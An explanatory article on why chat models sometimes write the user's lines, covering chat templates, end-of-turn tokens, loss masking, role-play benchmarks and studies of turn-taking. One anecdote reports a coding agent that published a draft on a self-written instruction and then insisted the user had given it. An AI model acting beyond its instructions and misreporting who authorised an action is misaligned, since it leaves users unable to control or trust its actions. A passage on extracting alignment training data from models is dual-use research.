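# When a chat model writes both sides of the conversation

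## What does it mean for a chat model to write both sides?

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. The person writes a message, the model writes a reply and stops, and the person writes again. Sometimes the model writes the person's messages too. For example, someone describes a tutoring session, an interview or a role-play and expects the model to open it, but the model writes the whole session in one reply, inventing the human's lines. In two related failures, a model finishes its answer and then writes the user's next message, or it acts on its own words as if the user had typed them.

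### A tutor and an invented student

Suppose a teacher wants a chat model to help a pupil with fractions and gives it these instructions:

> You are a patient maths tutor. The tutor asks the student one question at a time, waits, and gives a hint if the answer is wrong. The topic is adding fractions.

This is a set-up prompt, a message that describes a session's roles, steps and rules without giving the model a question to answer. The model can reply in two quite different ways.

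Reply A reads, "Hello! Today we'll practise adding fractions. What is 1/2 + 1/3?" The reply stops there so that the pupil can answer.

Reply B opens with the same greeting and the same question. The model then makes up a student, who answers 2/5 by adding the tops and the bottoms separately. The tutor hints that halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes, and suggests turning both into sixths. The made-up student adds 3/6 and 2/6 and gets 5/6. The tutor congratulates the student, and the reply ends before the real pupil has attempted anything.

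Reply B is good teaching, but no real pupil takes part in it. The mathematics is right, 2/5 is a mistake that real learners make, and the hint addresses its cause. The imagined tutor even asks only one question at a time.

### What the model receives

The pupil sees separate messages in a window, but the model receives one continuous string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and special symbols. It replies by adding one token after another to the end. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, starts from the fact that every model of this kind continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has been trained to chat. The surrounding software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some text. A chat template, a fixed format with special markers, turns that list into the string.

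Three roles are common. The user role is for the person's messages and the assistant role for the model's own. The system role holds the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. If the teacher puts the fractions text there and the pupil types a greeting, a template of the type that Alibaba's Qwen models use produces a string with these pieces, in this order:

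| Piece of the string | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the system turn | Chat template |
| "You are a patient maths tutor. The tutor asks the student one question at a time, waits, and gives a hint if the answer is wrong. The topic is adding fractions." | Teacher |
| An end-of-turn token | Chat template |
| A marker that opens the user turn | Chat template |
| "Hi, I'm ready." | Pupil |
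| An end-of-turn token | Chat template |
| A marker that opens the assistant turn | Chat template |
| The reply, with an end-of-turn token as its last symbol | Model |

The pupil's part of the string is the user turn, and the model's part is the assistant turn. If a teacher who means to play the pupil pastes the fractions text into a chat window, the text goes in the user turn instead, and the string then contains no greeting from a student.

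Much depends on the marker just before the reply, which in effect indicates whose words come next. Hugging Face warns that if a programmer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, so "Hi, I'm ready" might grow into a longer message from the pupil. (Some templates, such as Llama's, have no special tokens at this point and don't need them.) *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) had 11 open models answer a question, then added the marker that opens a user turn and let the same model go on writing. Only the label on the turn changed between the two steps.

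The label did not guarantee that the model would write like a user, though. Shekkizhar and colleagues measured how often the generated user turn responded to the answer before it. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B never did this when it always took its most probable next token, and did it 22% of the time when the software sampled more freely. Some of the failed turns repeated the original question, continued in the assistant's manner or set a new task.

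The other important symbol is the end-of-turn token, which a model writes to end its turn and hand control back. It works only if the software acts on it. Qwen's *Key Concepts* explains that Qwen's template appends this token to every turn and that generation is also set to stop there. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the harmony format for the gpt-oss models separates these two jobs, with one token to close a message and another to indicate that the model has finished and the software should stop generating. The separation is useful because a gpt-oss reply can contain several messages, with private reasoning before the answer, and software that stopped at the end of the first message would never reach the answer.

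Templates vary, even between models built from the same base model. Hugging Face compares two such chat models, one that puts markers around the user's messages and one that labels each speaker. It warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The roles vary too. OpenAI uses five for gpt-oss, and what most people would call the system prompt goes in a "developer" message. Qwen's template puts tool results, such as those from a web search, under the user role, so a user turn does not always contain text written by a human.

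### From base model to assistant

A model does not start out writing only one side of a conversation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. A model with only this training is called a base model. Predicting a forum thread means predicting everyone in it. Given the fractions text, a base model has no particular reason to write the tutor's next turn and then stop. A full lesson with both parts, a lesson plan, or three more sentences of instructions would all be natural continuations.

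A base model can still serve as a rough assistant. Developers give it a dialogue and let it complete only the assistant's part. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that opened with fourteen sample conversations to set the pattern. Post-training, a later stage, makes the model dependable in this role. Developers show it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want, including stopping when the reply is complete.

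How deep that change goes is debatable. Marks and colleagues hold that the finished assistant is still best understood as a character whose lines a predictive model writes, and that post-training mainly refines the character, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are roughly right, a chat model that produces reply B is doing something quite close to its original training, because it is writing both people in a scene, whereas the usual format has it write only one.

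### Script, run-on and misattribution

People who complain that a chatbot is "talking to itself" may mean any of three things, and the fractions lesson can illustrate each.

A scripted session is a single reply in which the model writes both its own lines and the human's. In reply B, for example, the tutor asks for 1/2 + 1/3, the scripted student answers 2/5, the tutor gives a hint, the student says 5/6, and the model emits its end-of-turn token. Software has trouble detecting the problem because the whole script is inside the assistant turn, which ends properly. Each response from Anthropic's API includes a field that records why generation stopped, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives the value "end_turn" for a reply that the model completed naturally. Reply A and reply B would both have this value.

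In a run-on turn, the model continues past the point where its turn should end and writes the next user message. For example, a model acting as a tutor asks "What is 1/2 + 1/3?" and should then produce an end-of-turn token. Instead, it starts a new user turn, writes "Is it 2/5?", and may go on to answer that too. In the Hugging Face thread *Model keeps generating multiple rounds of conversation*, a user reported that an open model offered help and then wrote a message from a user who needed help with maths homework. Such output can continue until it reaches a length limit, unless the programmer has set a stop sequence, a string such as "User:" that makes the software stop generating when it appears.

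A misattributed turn is text that the model wrote itself but later treats as having come from the user. Suppose the script with the answer 5/6 is already in the conversation, and the real pupil now types, "Sorry, I was away. What was the question?" The model replies, "You've already told me it's 5/6, well done," and moves on to harder fractions. The stakes are higher when the model is working as an agent. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Gareth Dwyer recounts how Anthropic's coding agent wrote itself an instruction to publish a draft, published it, and then insisted that Dwyer had given the instruction.

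The three cases can lead to one another or be hard to tell apart. If an invented user message stays in the record, the model may soon misattribute it. How clearly a scripted session differs from a run-on turn depends on the template. When special tokens mark the turns, a script can start every other line with "Student" and the software will still treat it as one assistant turn. But Marks and colleagues show Anthropic's standard format with ordinary words, "Human" and "Assistant", as the labels. In that format, a play with a character called Human looks much the same as a real change of speaker.

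### Why a script may be a fair reading

The fractions prompt is more ambiguous than it looks. Its first sentence addresses the model as "you" and gives it a part, but the second describes in the third person what "the tutor" does and what happens to "the student", much as a lesson plan or stage direction would. The prompt doesn't specify that the reader of the reply is the student. A teacher preparing a training day might send this prompt to get a sample lesson, and would find reply B useful and reply A strangely short. Even "waits" fits a script, where the tutor waits for the other character's line.

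People who write such prompts seem to have run into this. OpenAI's *teaching with ai* includes a sample prompt in which the model plays a student and the real student evaluates its explanations. The prompt includes the instructions "Do not simulate a scenario" and "Wait for the student to respond", which would be odd to add if models never did otherwise. In the forum thread *Chatbot chatting with itself*, one user reports that the model may write a full scene when the prompt doesn't say that this is a conversation, and that adding "this is a conversation between" usually fixes it. If a few words about the situation are enough to turn reply B into reply A, the problem was probably in how the model interpreted the request.

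"Probably" is needed because a model could write the same script without reading the prompt as a request for one. It might start writing reply A, reach the question mark, and continue because an answer is the most likely thing to come after a question. Changing the prompt while keeping the template the same helps to separate the two explanations. If "I am the student, please begin" removes the script, ambiguity in the prompt is the better explanation. If the model still invents a student, the better explanation is its tendency to continue an unfinished dialogue.

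A run-on turn cannot be defended that way. A person who wants a script wants it inside the model's reply, and no sensible reading of the fractions prompt asks the model to write the user's part of the string too. Either the model failed to emit its end-of-turn token or the software failed to act on it. Both are boundary failures, meaning failures of the mechanism that separates the two parties' words.

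Misattribution is also a boundary failure, but the boundary can fail in two places. The software may have labeled the model's text as the user's, in which case the model is correctly reading a false record. Or the record may be right and the model may lose track of who said what. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) at first blamed the software around the model, then added that readers had described similar confusions with other interfaces and other companies' models. It is still unclear which explanation fits those cases.

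There is good evidence that a model can fail to keep track of who wrote a message even when the message is labelled correctly. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed an identical message in the assistant, user or system turn of a conversation, so that only the template's markers differed. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal representations distinguished the message when it was in the model's own turn. Only seven models, all among those 13, also answered "you" when the researchers asked who had written it. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, gave that answer with a probability of 0.77 for text in its own turn and at most 0.07 for text in the others.

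Li and colleagues then edited the internal mark in six of the models that had recognised their own messages. When they removed it, the models almost entirely stopped recognising those messages. When they copied it onto a user's message, the models identified that message as their own, weakly in some cases and strongly in others. The edits also affected a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had sent an earlier message. Nobody asked about authorship, but altering the mark could still make a model play the wrong part. This resembles a tutor congratulating a pupil on an answer the pupil never gave. The messages in these tests were not necessarily written by the model, so the results concern how well a model keeps track of the template's labels. They don't cover cases where the software applied the wrong label in the first place.

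## Which prompts and models have produced it?

Most of the evidence that chat models write the human's lines is anecdotal. Developers have described it in GPT-3.5, in Google's Gemini and in a chatbot from a programming course. A company that runs a character app says it is one of its users' most common problems, and teaching prompts have included instructions against it since 2023. Hardly anyone has counted how often it happens, and the one large set of repeated runs that comes close to a count contained no cases.

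### Prompts that forbid it

*Assigning AI* (2023), by Ethan and Lilach Mollick of the Wharton School, describes seven ways for students to use a chat model, including as a tutor, coach or practice partner, and gives prompts for teachers to copy. Most of these are set-up prompts like the fractions one. The tutor prompt, for example, has the model ask what the student wants to learn, wait for a reply, then ask about the student's level and wait again.

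The simulator prompt is more explicit. A student practises a skill in an invented situation, such as a team meeting where people disagree, and the model plays the other people. The prompt assigns the parts and then adds "Do not play my role." For teachers writing their own version, the paper gives the example of a job interview and suggests the line "Don't play both roles."

The paper doesn't report the simulator or the tutor answering for the student, though its authors had probably seen or heard of a model playing both parts. It lists invented facts, loops, and students who get caught up in the story as problems with the simulator, and it notes that the tutor sometimes asks several questions at once.

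An appendix records which prompts worked in which products in mid-2023:

| Prompt | ChatGPT 4 | ChatGPT 3.5 | Bing, creative mode | Claude | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Coach, team reflection | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Coach, project premortem | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Mentor | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Teammate | yes | sometimes | yes | sometimes | no |
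| Student | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Simulator | yes | sometimes | yes | sometimes | no |

The two columns with a "yes" in every row show the same model, because Bing's creative mode used GPT-4. In the other columns, the tutor prompt failed completely, and the simulator prompt sometimes worked in ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude but never in Bard.

The table can't be used to count scripted sessions, because Mollick and Mollick don't explain how the prompts failed. A tutor that asked four questions at once, gave away the answer or refused the role might also have earned a "no". The results don't follow the wording of the prompts either. The student prompt contains "Do not simulate a scenario" and worked everywhere, while the simulator prompt has the plainest ban of all and often failed. The table is good evidence that models of that time differed widely in how well they followed set-up prompts.

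In August 2023 OpenAI printed four of the couple's prompts in its guide for teachers, noting that they had developed them for GPT-4. In one, the model interviews a teacher to plan a lesson. It first asks for the topic and grade, then what the class already knows. The second step includes the instruction "Do not respond for the teacher." By then the model has enough information to make up a likely answer. The guide isn't independent evidence of the problem, because the same two people wrote the prompts in both publications.

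Mollick and Mollick later made their tutor prompt stricter in *Prompt*, an online collection that gives separate versions for different models. The 2023 tutor prompt had only told the model to wait. The collection's GPT-4 version also tells it never to move on until the student responds, and adds "Do not respond for the student." The version for Bing and Claude has the first addition but not the second. GPT-4 had passed every row of the earlier table, yet its version includes the explicit ban. Perhaps GPT-4 did sometimes answer for the student, or perhaps the line was a precaution. The pattern is reversed in the prompt that has the model play a student. There, the Claude and Bing version says "You only play the role of student", and the GPT-4 version has no such line. These differences are too irregular to show which models were prone to the problem.

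Other prompt writers have used similar wording. *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Clinical Case Simulation in Temporomandibular Disorder Education* (November 2025) had ChatGPT-3.5 play a patient for dental students to interview. The prompt told the model to act only as the patient and always to wait for the student's questions. *DuplexGen* (2026) uses a model to turn written chats into spoken ones, one turn at a time. Its prompt for the assistant's side includes "Do not simulate the rest of the conversation". The model's input includes the complete written conversation, so without that instruction it could easily carry on to the end.

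These later bans may add little to the evidence, because people copy prompts from one another. Mollick and Mollick's paper alone has been downloaded 58,909 times from the research site SSRN. A line written after a real failure in 2023 could still be in use years later with models that don't fail that way.

### What developers have reported

A team making a game in Unity used GPT-3.5 to play the mother of a boy called John, with the player as John. They instructed the model not to simulate a conversation, but it sometimes talked to itself instead of to the player. The team saw this when their program used the API, the interface that lets software send the model messages directly, but never in ChatGPT.

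The prompt may have contributed. It told the model to play the mother and also to narrate her face and movements. One of its sample messages put her name before her line, as in a script. It also asked the model to end each message with at least two of John's possible replies, as options for the player, while forbidding it to write the conversation itself. The developers' description sounds like a scripted session, but they didn't post a faulty reply, so it could also have been a run-on turn.

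The course chatbot in *Chatbot chatting with itself* is a clearer case. A learner had translated the system prompt of a pizza-ordering bot into Portuguese. In the prompt, the bot greets the customer, takes the order, asks about pickup or delivery, and collects payment. The learner expected a greeting, but before they clicked the chat button, the model produced a complete dialogue in which the customer gave a street address. This was a scripted session, with both speakers in what should have been the bot's first message. It may have mattered that the learner hadn't sent anything yet, because the model had a description of an entire order and little or nothing from a customer to respond to.

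A second person pasted the Portuguese prompt into their own copy of the program, left the rest of the code alone, and got the same behaviour. The original English prompt worked normally. Few of the other reports include a test like this, in which only the prompt changed.

People in the thread offered two explanations. The first was that the model had confused the roles, because the prompt called the speakers "RoboAtendente" and "cliente" while the software called them "assistant" and "user". The original poster fixed the problem by adding a line that matched up the names. But another learner then got a full dialogue in English by replacing the friendly, conversational style with a rude one, regardless of where in the prompt the new instruction went. The second explanation, offered in reply, was that this edit had removed the word "conversational", so the model no longer had a cue that it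 was in a conversation. That could explain the rude bot, but the Portuguese prompt still contained "muito conversacional" and had produced a script anyway. Neither explanation fits both cases well. Nobody in the thread named the model or said how many attempts they had made.

Reports about Gemini describe it continuing past the end of its own turn and writing the user's next message. *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, from early 2025, describes a test of how well the model handled different languages. The user asked questions about a document but deliberately left the document out. Gemini answered them correctly, then wrote the user's next message, which promised to provide the text and then provided one. In another example, the model filled in a Spanish grammar exercise, added a message congratulating it on the correct answers, and started on the next exercise.

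Nobody had described a session to Gemini or given it a part to play, so an ambiguous set-up prompt can't explain these replies. The cause could be the model or the software around it. The first user used Gemini through Open WebUI, a separate chat interface. This user suspected that Google had trained the model on too many long conversations, but called this speculation. A second user had seen the same thing and solved it by generating the reply again with a lower length limit, so it evidently didn't happen on every attempt.

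*A rare bug feedback* describes a more extreme case. A user of Gemini Pro had filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. To continue, the user exported the conversation and pasted it into a new session. The pasted text was 700,000 tokens long and contained hundreds of messages labelled "[user]" or "[model]". In the new session, the model would answer a question or two, then invent questions from "[user]" and answer them until it reached the output limit. The user pointed out that a paying customer could be billed for all of this output.

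This is a run-on turn, because the model finishes its answer and goes straight on to the user's next question. But the labels were ordinary text that the user had pasted in. The chat template's real markers may have been in the right places throughout, in which case the software would have treated the whole output as one very long assistant turn. A Google forum reply suggested putting a very clear instruction after the pasted history, but nobody in the thread reported whether this worked.

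None of these users described the model later mistaking its invented lines for something they had written. Reports of misattributed turns come mainly from people working with coding agents.

### Characters who speak for the user

Complaints are most common in character apps, where a person writes one character in a story and the model plays another. JanitorAI's *Writing Style & Talking to the Bot*, a help page updated in July 2025, calls the bot speaking for the user "one of the most common issues". In these cases, the model writes the words, actions or thoughts of the user's character. The company is well placed to know what its users complain about, but it gives no figures. It adds that the model is more likely to do this when users leave gaps, for instance by writing only dialogue.

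SillyTavern, a program for role-play with various models, has documentation that points the same way. It describes "Do not decide what {{user}} says or does" as a common line in prompts, where the word in braces stands for the user's name. (How well such lines work is another matter, and both sources suggest alternatives.)

These replies are scripted sessions, though often very short. The model may write a single sentence in which the user's character steps back and apologises, then return to its own character. Fiction also makes the mistake easier, since a narrator normally describes everyone in a scene. A user who writes only "I open the door" may be happy for the model to describe the hand on the handle but annoyed when it adds a line of speech for the character. Counting the failures therefore requires a rule about where description ends and speaking for someone begins.

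*Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes a role-play test from MiniMax, which makes the Talkie character app. The test treats "AI Speaks for User" as a specific failure. Models play both the app's character and the user for 100 turns, with three runs of each scenario. Another model then looks for faults in the character's side only. MiniMax concentrates on faults because people agree much more about what makes a reply wrong than about what makes one good.

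The published results don't give a separate rate for speaking on the user's behalf. *role play bench* (MiniMax, 2026), the public version of the test, combines it with two other faults, ignoring the user and refusing too much, in a single interaction score out of 100. Eleven model entries scored between 82.83, for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 97.51, for MiniMax's own M2-her. GPT-5.1 scored 97.05 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.08. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.90 on its high thinking setting and 86.51 on its low one. A model could score low without ever writing the user's lines, for example by ignoring what the user wrote.

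The test also doesn't cover the opening of a conversation, where the fractions tutor goes wrong. Each scenario in *role play bench* supplies the character's opening message and the user's first reply, so the model begins with an example of two parties taking turns. The tutor has no such example when it writes Reply B, the scripted lesson. The public data could still answer a narrower question. MiniMax released 3,135 dialogues, 1,485 in English and 1,650 in Chinese, and anyone could count the replies in which the character speaks for the user.

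### How often does it happen?

The closest thing to a rate for teaching prompts comes from a medical study. In *Novel Evaluation Metric and Quantified Performance of ChatGPT-4 Patient Management Simulations*, Scherr, Spina and colleagues (2025) ran one set-up prompt 360 times in March and April 2024. The prompt asked ChatGPT-4 to invent a patient with an asthma attack and quiz the user on treatment, one question at a time. The tester gave correct treatments in half the runs and added an unnecessary antibiotic in the other half. The researchers found that all 360 simulations went step by step, accepted free-form answers and were interactive.

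Scherr and colleagues didn't count scripted sessions separately, but a reply that treated the patient on the student's behalf should have failed the test of interactivity. If so, and if the runs were independent, the true rate for that prompt and model was probably low. With zero occurrences in 360 trials, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/360), or about 0.8%.

Taking turns was evidently much easier for the model than keeping quiet about an error. The prompt also told it to keep the right answers until the end, but it held back its feedback in only 200 of the 360 runs, and in only 43 of the 180 runs where the tester made the mistake with the antibiotic.

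This result may not carry over to other prompts. Scherr and colleagues used a prompt that earlier work had already validated, which would probably have ruled out any version that produced scripts. Their prompt also makes it unusually clear who is speaking, with phrases like "you ask me" and "I write out what I would do". The fractions prompt talks about "the tutor" and "the student", so the low rate here tells us little about how often that prompt produces scripts.

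Apart from some measurements on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, there seems to be no published figure for how often a set-up prompt leads to a scripted session. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested what models write once the software has opened a user turn for them, not how often they write the user's words unasked. For interview practice and therapy role-play with 2026 models, even individual reports are hard to find. People who get a scripted interview may just try again without reporting it.

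Educators may now worry more about other problems, though the evidence is slight. *Empowering Educators to Build AI Chatbots in Health Professions Education* (Goh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists revealing too much, writing too much and drifting out of character as problems for teachers to fix after a pilot test. Its sample prompt for a psychiatric patient has no instruction against playing the clinician. Perhaps newer models seldom need one. But a reply that scripts both sides of the conversation would also be very long, so a teacher could easily record the problem as excessive length.

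It would be easy to count how often the fractions prompt produces the fault. The count should record the exact model version and settings, since the game developers saw the fault through the API but never in ChatGPT. It should also record the full system prompt and the first user message, because an empty message gives the model nothing to answer, unlike a pupil's "Hi, I'm ready". The prompt's wording should vary in small, controlled ways, because a change of tone was enough to make the pizza bot write a whole dialogue instead of a greeting.

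Each combination needs many fresh attempts. Twenty good replies in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%, and lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300. The researchers would also need to keep the raw output, including the special tokens, because a scripted session and a run-on turn can look identical in a chat window.

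## Why can a model trained to answer also write the user's lines?

A chat model can write believable user lines because pretraining teaches it to predict every speaker in a text, and post-training does little to remove that ability. Post-training focuses on the assistant's lines and usually doesn't measure how well the model predicts the user's. The model stays on its own side mostly because it has learned to produce the end-of-turn token at the right moment, which it can fail to do.

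### What training counts

Training a base model to predict the next token means adjusting its parameters to make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when p is close to 1, and adds more as p gets smaller. The sum includes every token, whoever is speaking. In a transcript of the fractions lesson, a bad prediction of the pupil's "2/5" adds as much to the loss as an equally bad prediction of the tutor's hint.

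Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. The formula barely changes:

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

The added factor m_t, called a mask, is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all the others. At the start of the fractions lesson it has these values:

| Piece of the transcript | m_t |
|---|---|
| The teacher's instructions | 0 |
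| "Hi, I'm ready." | 0 |
| Marker that opens the assistant turn | 0 |
| "What is 1/2 + 1/3?" | 1 |
| End-of-turn token after the question | 1 |
| Marker that opens the next user turn | 0 |
| "Is it 2/5?" | 0 |

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a paper on training chat models with openly available data, uses a mask of this kind, counting only the tokens between an assistant marker and the next user marker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking: the model's job is to answer, and counting the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Masking is common but not universal. In TRL, Hugging Face's post-training software, developers must turn on a setting to train only on assistant messages, according to the *TRL documentation*. A model trained without a mask is trained directly to write users' messages.

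The mask removes the penalty for predicting the pupil's words badly, but those words stay in the input. To predict the tutor's hint, the model must use the pupil's wrong answer. Masked training therefore teaches the model how the two sides relate. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) illustrates this relation with a request for a tiramisu recipe. A tuned model should supply the recipe, whereas a model that only continued the pattern might add a request for a cake recipe. The masked loss does not require the model to get worse at writing such requests.

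Training with a masked loss, which leaves out the user's side, may still make a model worse at writing that side, because the same parameters produce both. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) tested this loss, which they call the most common choice, on several base models. After masked training, the models gave the training prompts a lower probability than before. The probability of the correct responses hardly changed, except in Mistral-7B.

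Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that this loss makes models worse at understanding instructions, and they propose giving prompt tokens a small weight instead of zero. They tried 35 combinations of weights on each of five models and three datasets, and the standard mask never gave the best average score. The average improvement of 6.55% is inflated because they picked the best combination in each case after seeing the scores. Developers who followed this advice would train their models to write users' messages, even though they only wanted better answers.

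Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes a whole reply to a prompt, an automatic check or a second model scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The prompt is again supplied to the model, so this method isn't meant to improve its imitation of users either. Replies that run on into an invented user message should become rarer if they score badly, but they could become more common if the scoring favours finishing the whole task at once.

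### Stopping is a prediction too

The end-of-turn token is an ordinary entry in the model's vocabulary, and the model has no separate mechanism for waiting. At every step the model gives each possible next token a probability, including this one. After asking "What is 1/2 + 1/3?", a well-trained tutor model gives the end-of-turn token most of the probability. Some goes to another remark from the tutor, such as "Take your time", and a little may go to the start of a pupil's answer.

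This is why the mask must be 1 on the end-of-turn token. Otherwise the model could train on thousands of good replies without learning that they end. It would learn the tutor's tone and habit of asking one question at a time, but then continue past the question with whatever text was likely under the base model.

Developers can accidentally keep a model from learning when to stop. In an older version of its documentation, Hugging Face warns against using the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short examples to the length of the others in a batch. Training software normally leaves padding out of the loss. If the two tokens are the same, it can also leave out the real end markers, and the model may not learn to predict them.

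Templates can cause a similar problem. To train on assistant messages only, TRL needs a template with markers around the assistant's output, and Hugging Face notes that most templates supplied with models lack them. A developer who places the closing marker one token too early will exclude the end-of-turn token from training. Some training software also lets developers train on the end-of-turn token after every assistant turn or only after the last one in a conversation. The second option gives the model less training in ending its turn mid-conversation.

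Even a very reliable model will sometimes miss. Suppose a model ends its turn correctly with probability 0.999. The chance of at least one run-on turn in n turns is then 1 − 0.999^n, assuming that each turn is independent of the others:

| Number of turns | Chance of at least one run-on turn |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

A pupil in a 20-turn lesson will probably never see a run-on turn from such a model, but someone who leaves an agent working for hundreds of turns may well see one. To bring the figure for 200 turns down to 1%, the model would have to succeed with probability 0.99995, failing only once in 20,000 turns.

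The 0.999 is only an illustration, and real failures are unlikely to be independent. The Gemini user who pasted in an old conversation got one invented question after another. If failures cluster like this, then at the same average rate, fewer conversations will contain a failure than the table suggests, but those that do will contain several.

How the software picks tokens also affects how often the model misses the end of its turn. If the software always takes the most probable token, a model that gives the end-of-turn token a probability of 0.999 at the right place will never miss it there. If the software samples, picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the model will miss it about once in a thousand times. A miss doesn't necessarily produce a user's line, since the tutor may just add "Take your time" and then stop.

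### What remains of the user's side

A chat model that runs on past its answer can continue with a plausible user message, because it needs no topic or example to write one. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave models only the marker that opens a user turn, and the models filled the turn with a plausible request. The researchers repeated this with two versions of Llama 3 and had the models answer their own requests, collecting four million pairs of messages and replies. The smaller model wrote three million user messages in about an hour and a half on a server with four graphics processors. Answering them took 50 hours.

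The invented messages were good enough to train on. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 filtered pairs from the larger model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model compares answers, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 Turbo 25.1% of the time after an adjustment for length, compared with 22.9% for Meta's chat version of the same base model. Meta's version did much better on school mathematics, scoring 71.7% against 47.9%. This may be because reasoning problems made up only a small part of the invented requests.

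Xu and colleagues add that the method works even on models trained with the user's messages masked. They suspect that models keep an implicit memory of what users' instructions look like, but leave the question for later research.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied this question in OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They used the model to generate a million texts from the marker that opens a user turn, then looked for the training example closest in meaning to each. Some texts were near copies. In one multiple-choice arithmetic problem, only the wrong options differed from the training example. Texts generated from the user marker were also closer to the post-training data, on average, than texts generated from the beginning-of-text token alone. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the model associates the chat markers with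 this data because they appear only in post-training. If so, the user marker leads the model to write the kind of message users sent in the training examples.

Their result for reinforcement learning is more surprising, because that method has no term for predicting the prompt. They tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers had trained on mathematics problems directly from a Qwen2.5 base model. Given the opening of its template, the model wrote a problem, worked through it and answered it. Some of these problems were word-for-word copies of training problems. Many of the training problems were also more likely than under the base model, in some cases rising in probability from about 10^-11 to 10^-5. Barbero and colleagues don't know what mechanism causes this.

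This need not conflict with the drop that Chatterjee and colleagues measured, because they averaged over a broad mixture of prompts after supervised training, while Barbero and colleagues followed particular mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. Evidently the user's side can move in either direction when the training objective ignores it.

Writing a pupil's lines in a lesson is harder than writing an opening message, because the pupil has to react to the tutor. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether models can write such reactions by having them answer a question and then continue under a user marker. The questions came from five benchmarks covering school mathematics, graduate-level science and instruction following. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each user turn responded to the answer, and its judgments matched those of human annotators in 90.5% of the cases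 they checked.

The models in the study that were better at answering questions were not better at writing the user's reaction. These Qwen3.5 models range from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, and their accuracy on school mathematics rose with size from 41.6% to 96.8%. When the software always took the most probable token, none of them wrote a genuine follow-up to more than 1% of these problems.

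The failures differed from one family of models to another:

| Models | Most common kind of user turn | Share of user turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Repeats the original question | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss | Repeats or paraphrases the assistant's answer | 70.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | Plans an answer, as the assistant would | 43.0% |

The Qwen result fits the Magpie experiment. If most training conversations consist of one question and one answer, a question nearly always follows a user marker, so the model may write one even where a reaction would make more sense. Shekkizhar and colleagues consider this explanation but couldn't inspect the models' training data.

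Two further tests changed the assistant's answer to give the user something obvious to say. The first cut off about the last quarter of the answer. On school mathematics, genuine follow-ups such as "Complete your answer" then rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24% for gpt-oss-120b, while Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0%.

The second test is closer to the tutor's situation, because the answer ended with a question such as "What do you think?" On one instruction-following benchmark, the rate of follow-ups from gpt-oss-120b rose from 1.3% to 25.7%. The rate for GLM-4.7 hardly changed, and the rate for the largest Qwen model fell from 7.7% to 4.7%. When the software opens a user turn right after a question, only some models evidently become more likely to write a sensible reply.

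Shekkizhar and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on about 5,000 examples of longer conversations about mathematics, using only the assistant's turns as training targets. On the same benchmark, its rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 48%, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. A version trained by reinforcement learning kept its accuracy and reached a follow-up rate of 10%. Neither method trained the model to write user turns, so practice at the assistant's turns in longer conversations was enough to improve the user's turns as well.

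### How well do assistants play users?

Developers sometimes use a model to simulate users, so they can test a chatbot on thousands of conversations without recruiting people. They usually make such a user simulator by telling a chat model to act as a user. The results show how much of the user's side a chat model can write when asked, and how strongly its training as an assistant interferes.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, compared such simulators with models trained to write the user's turns. They reversed the usual training, using about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations from a collection called WildChat to teach a model to predict what the user wrote, given a short summary of what the user wanted. They then measured perplexity on conversations the models hadn't seen, including some from a second collection, PRISM. A perplexity of 10 means that a model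 predicts about as badly as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

| Model | Perplexity on WildChat users | Perplexity on PRISM users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on user turns | 4.33 | 7.42 |

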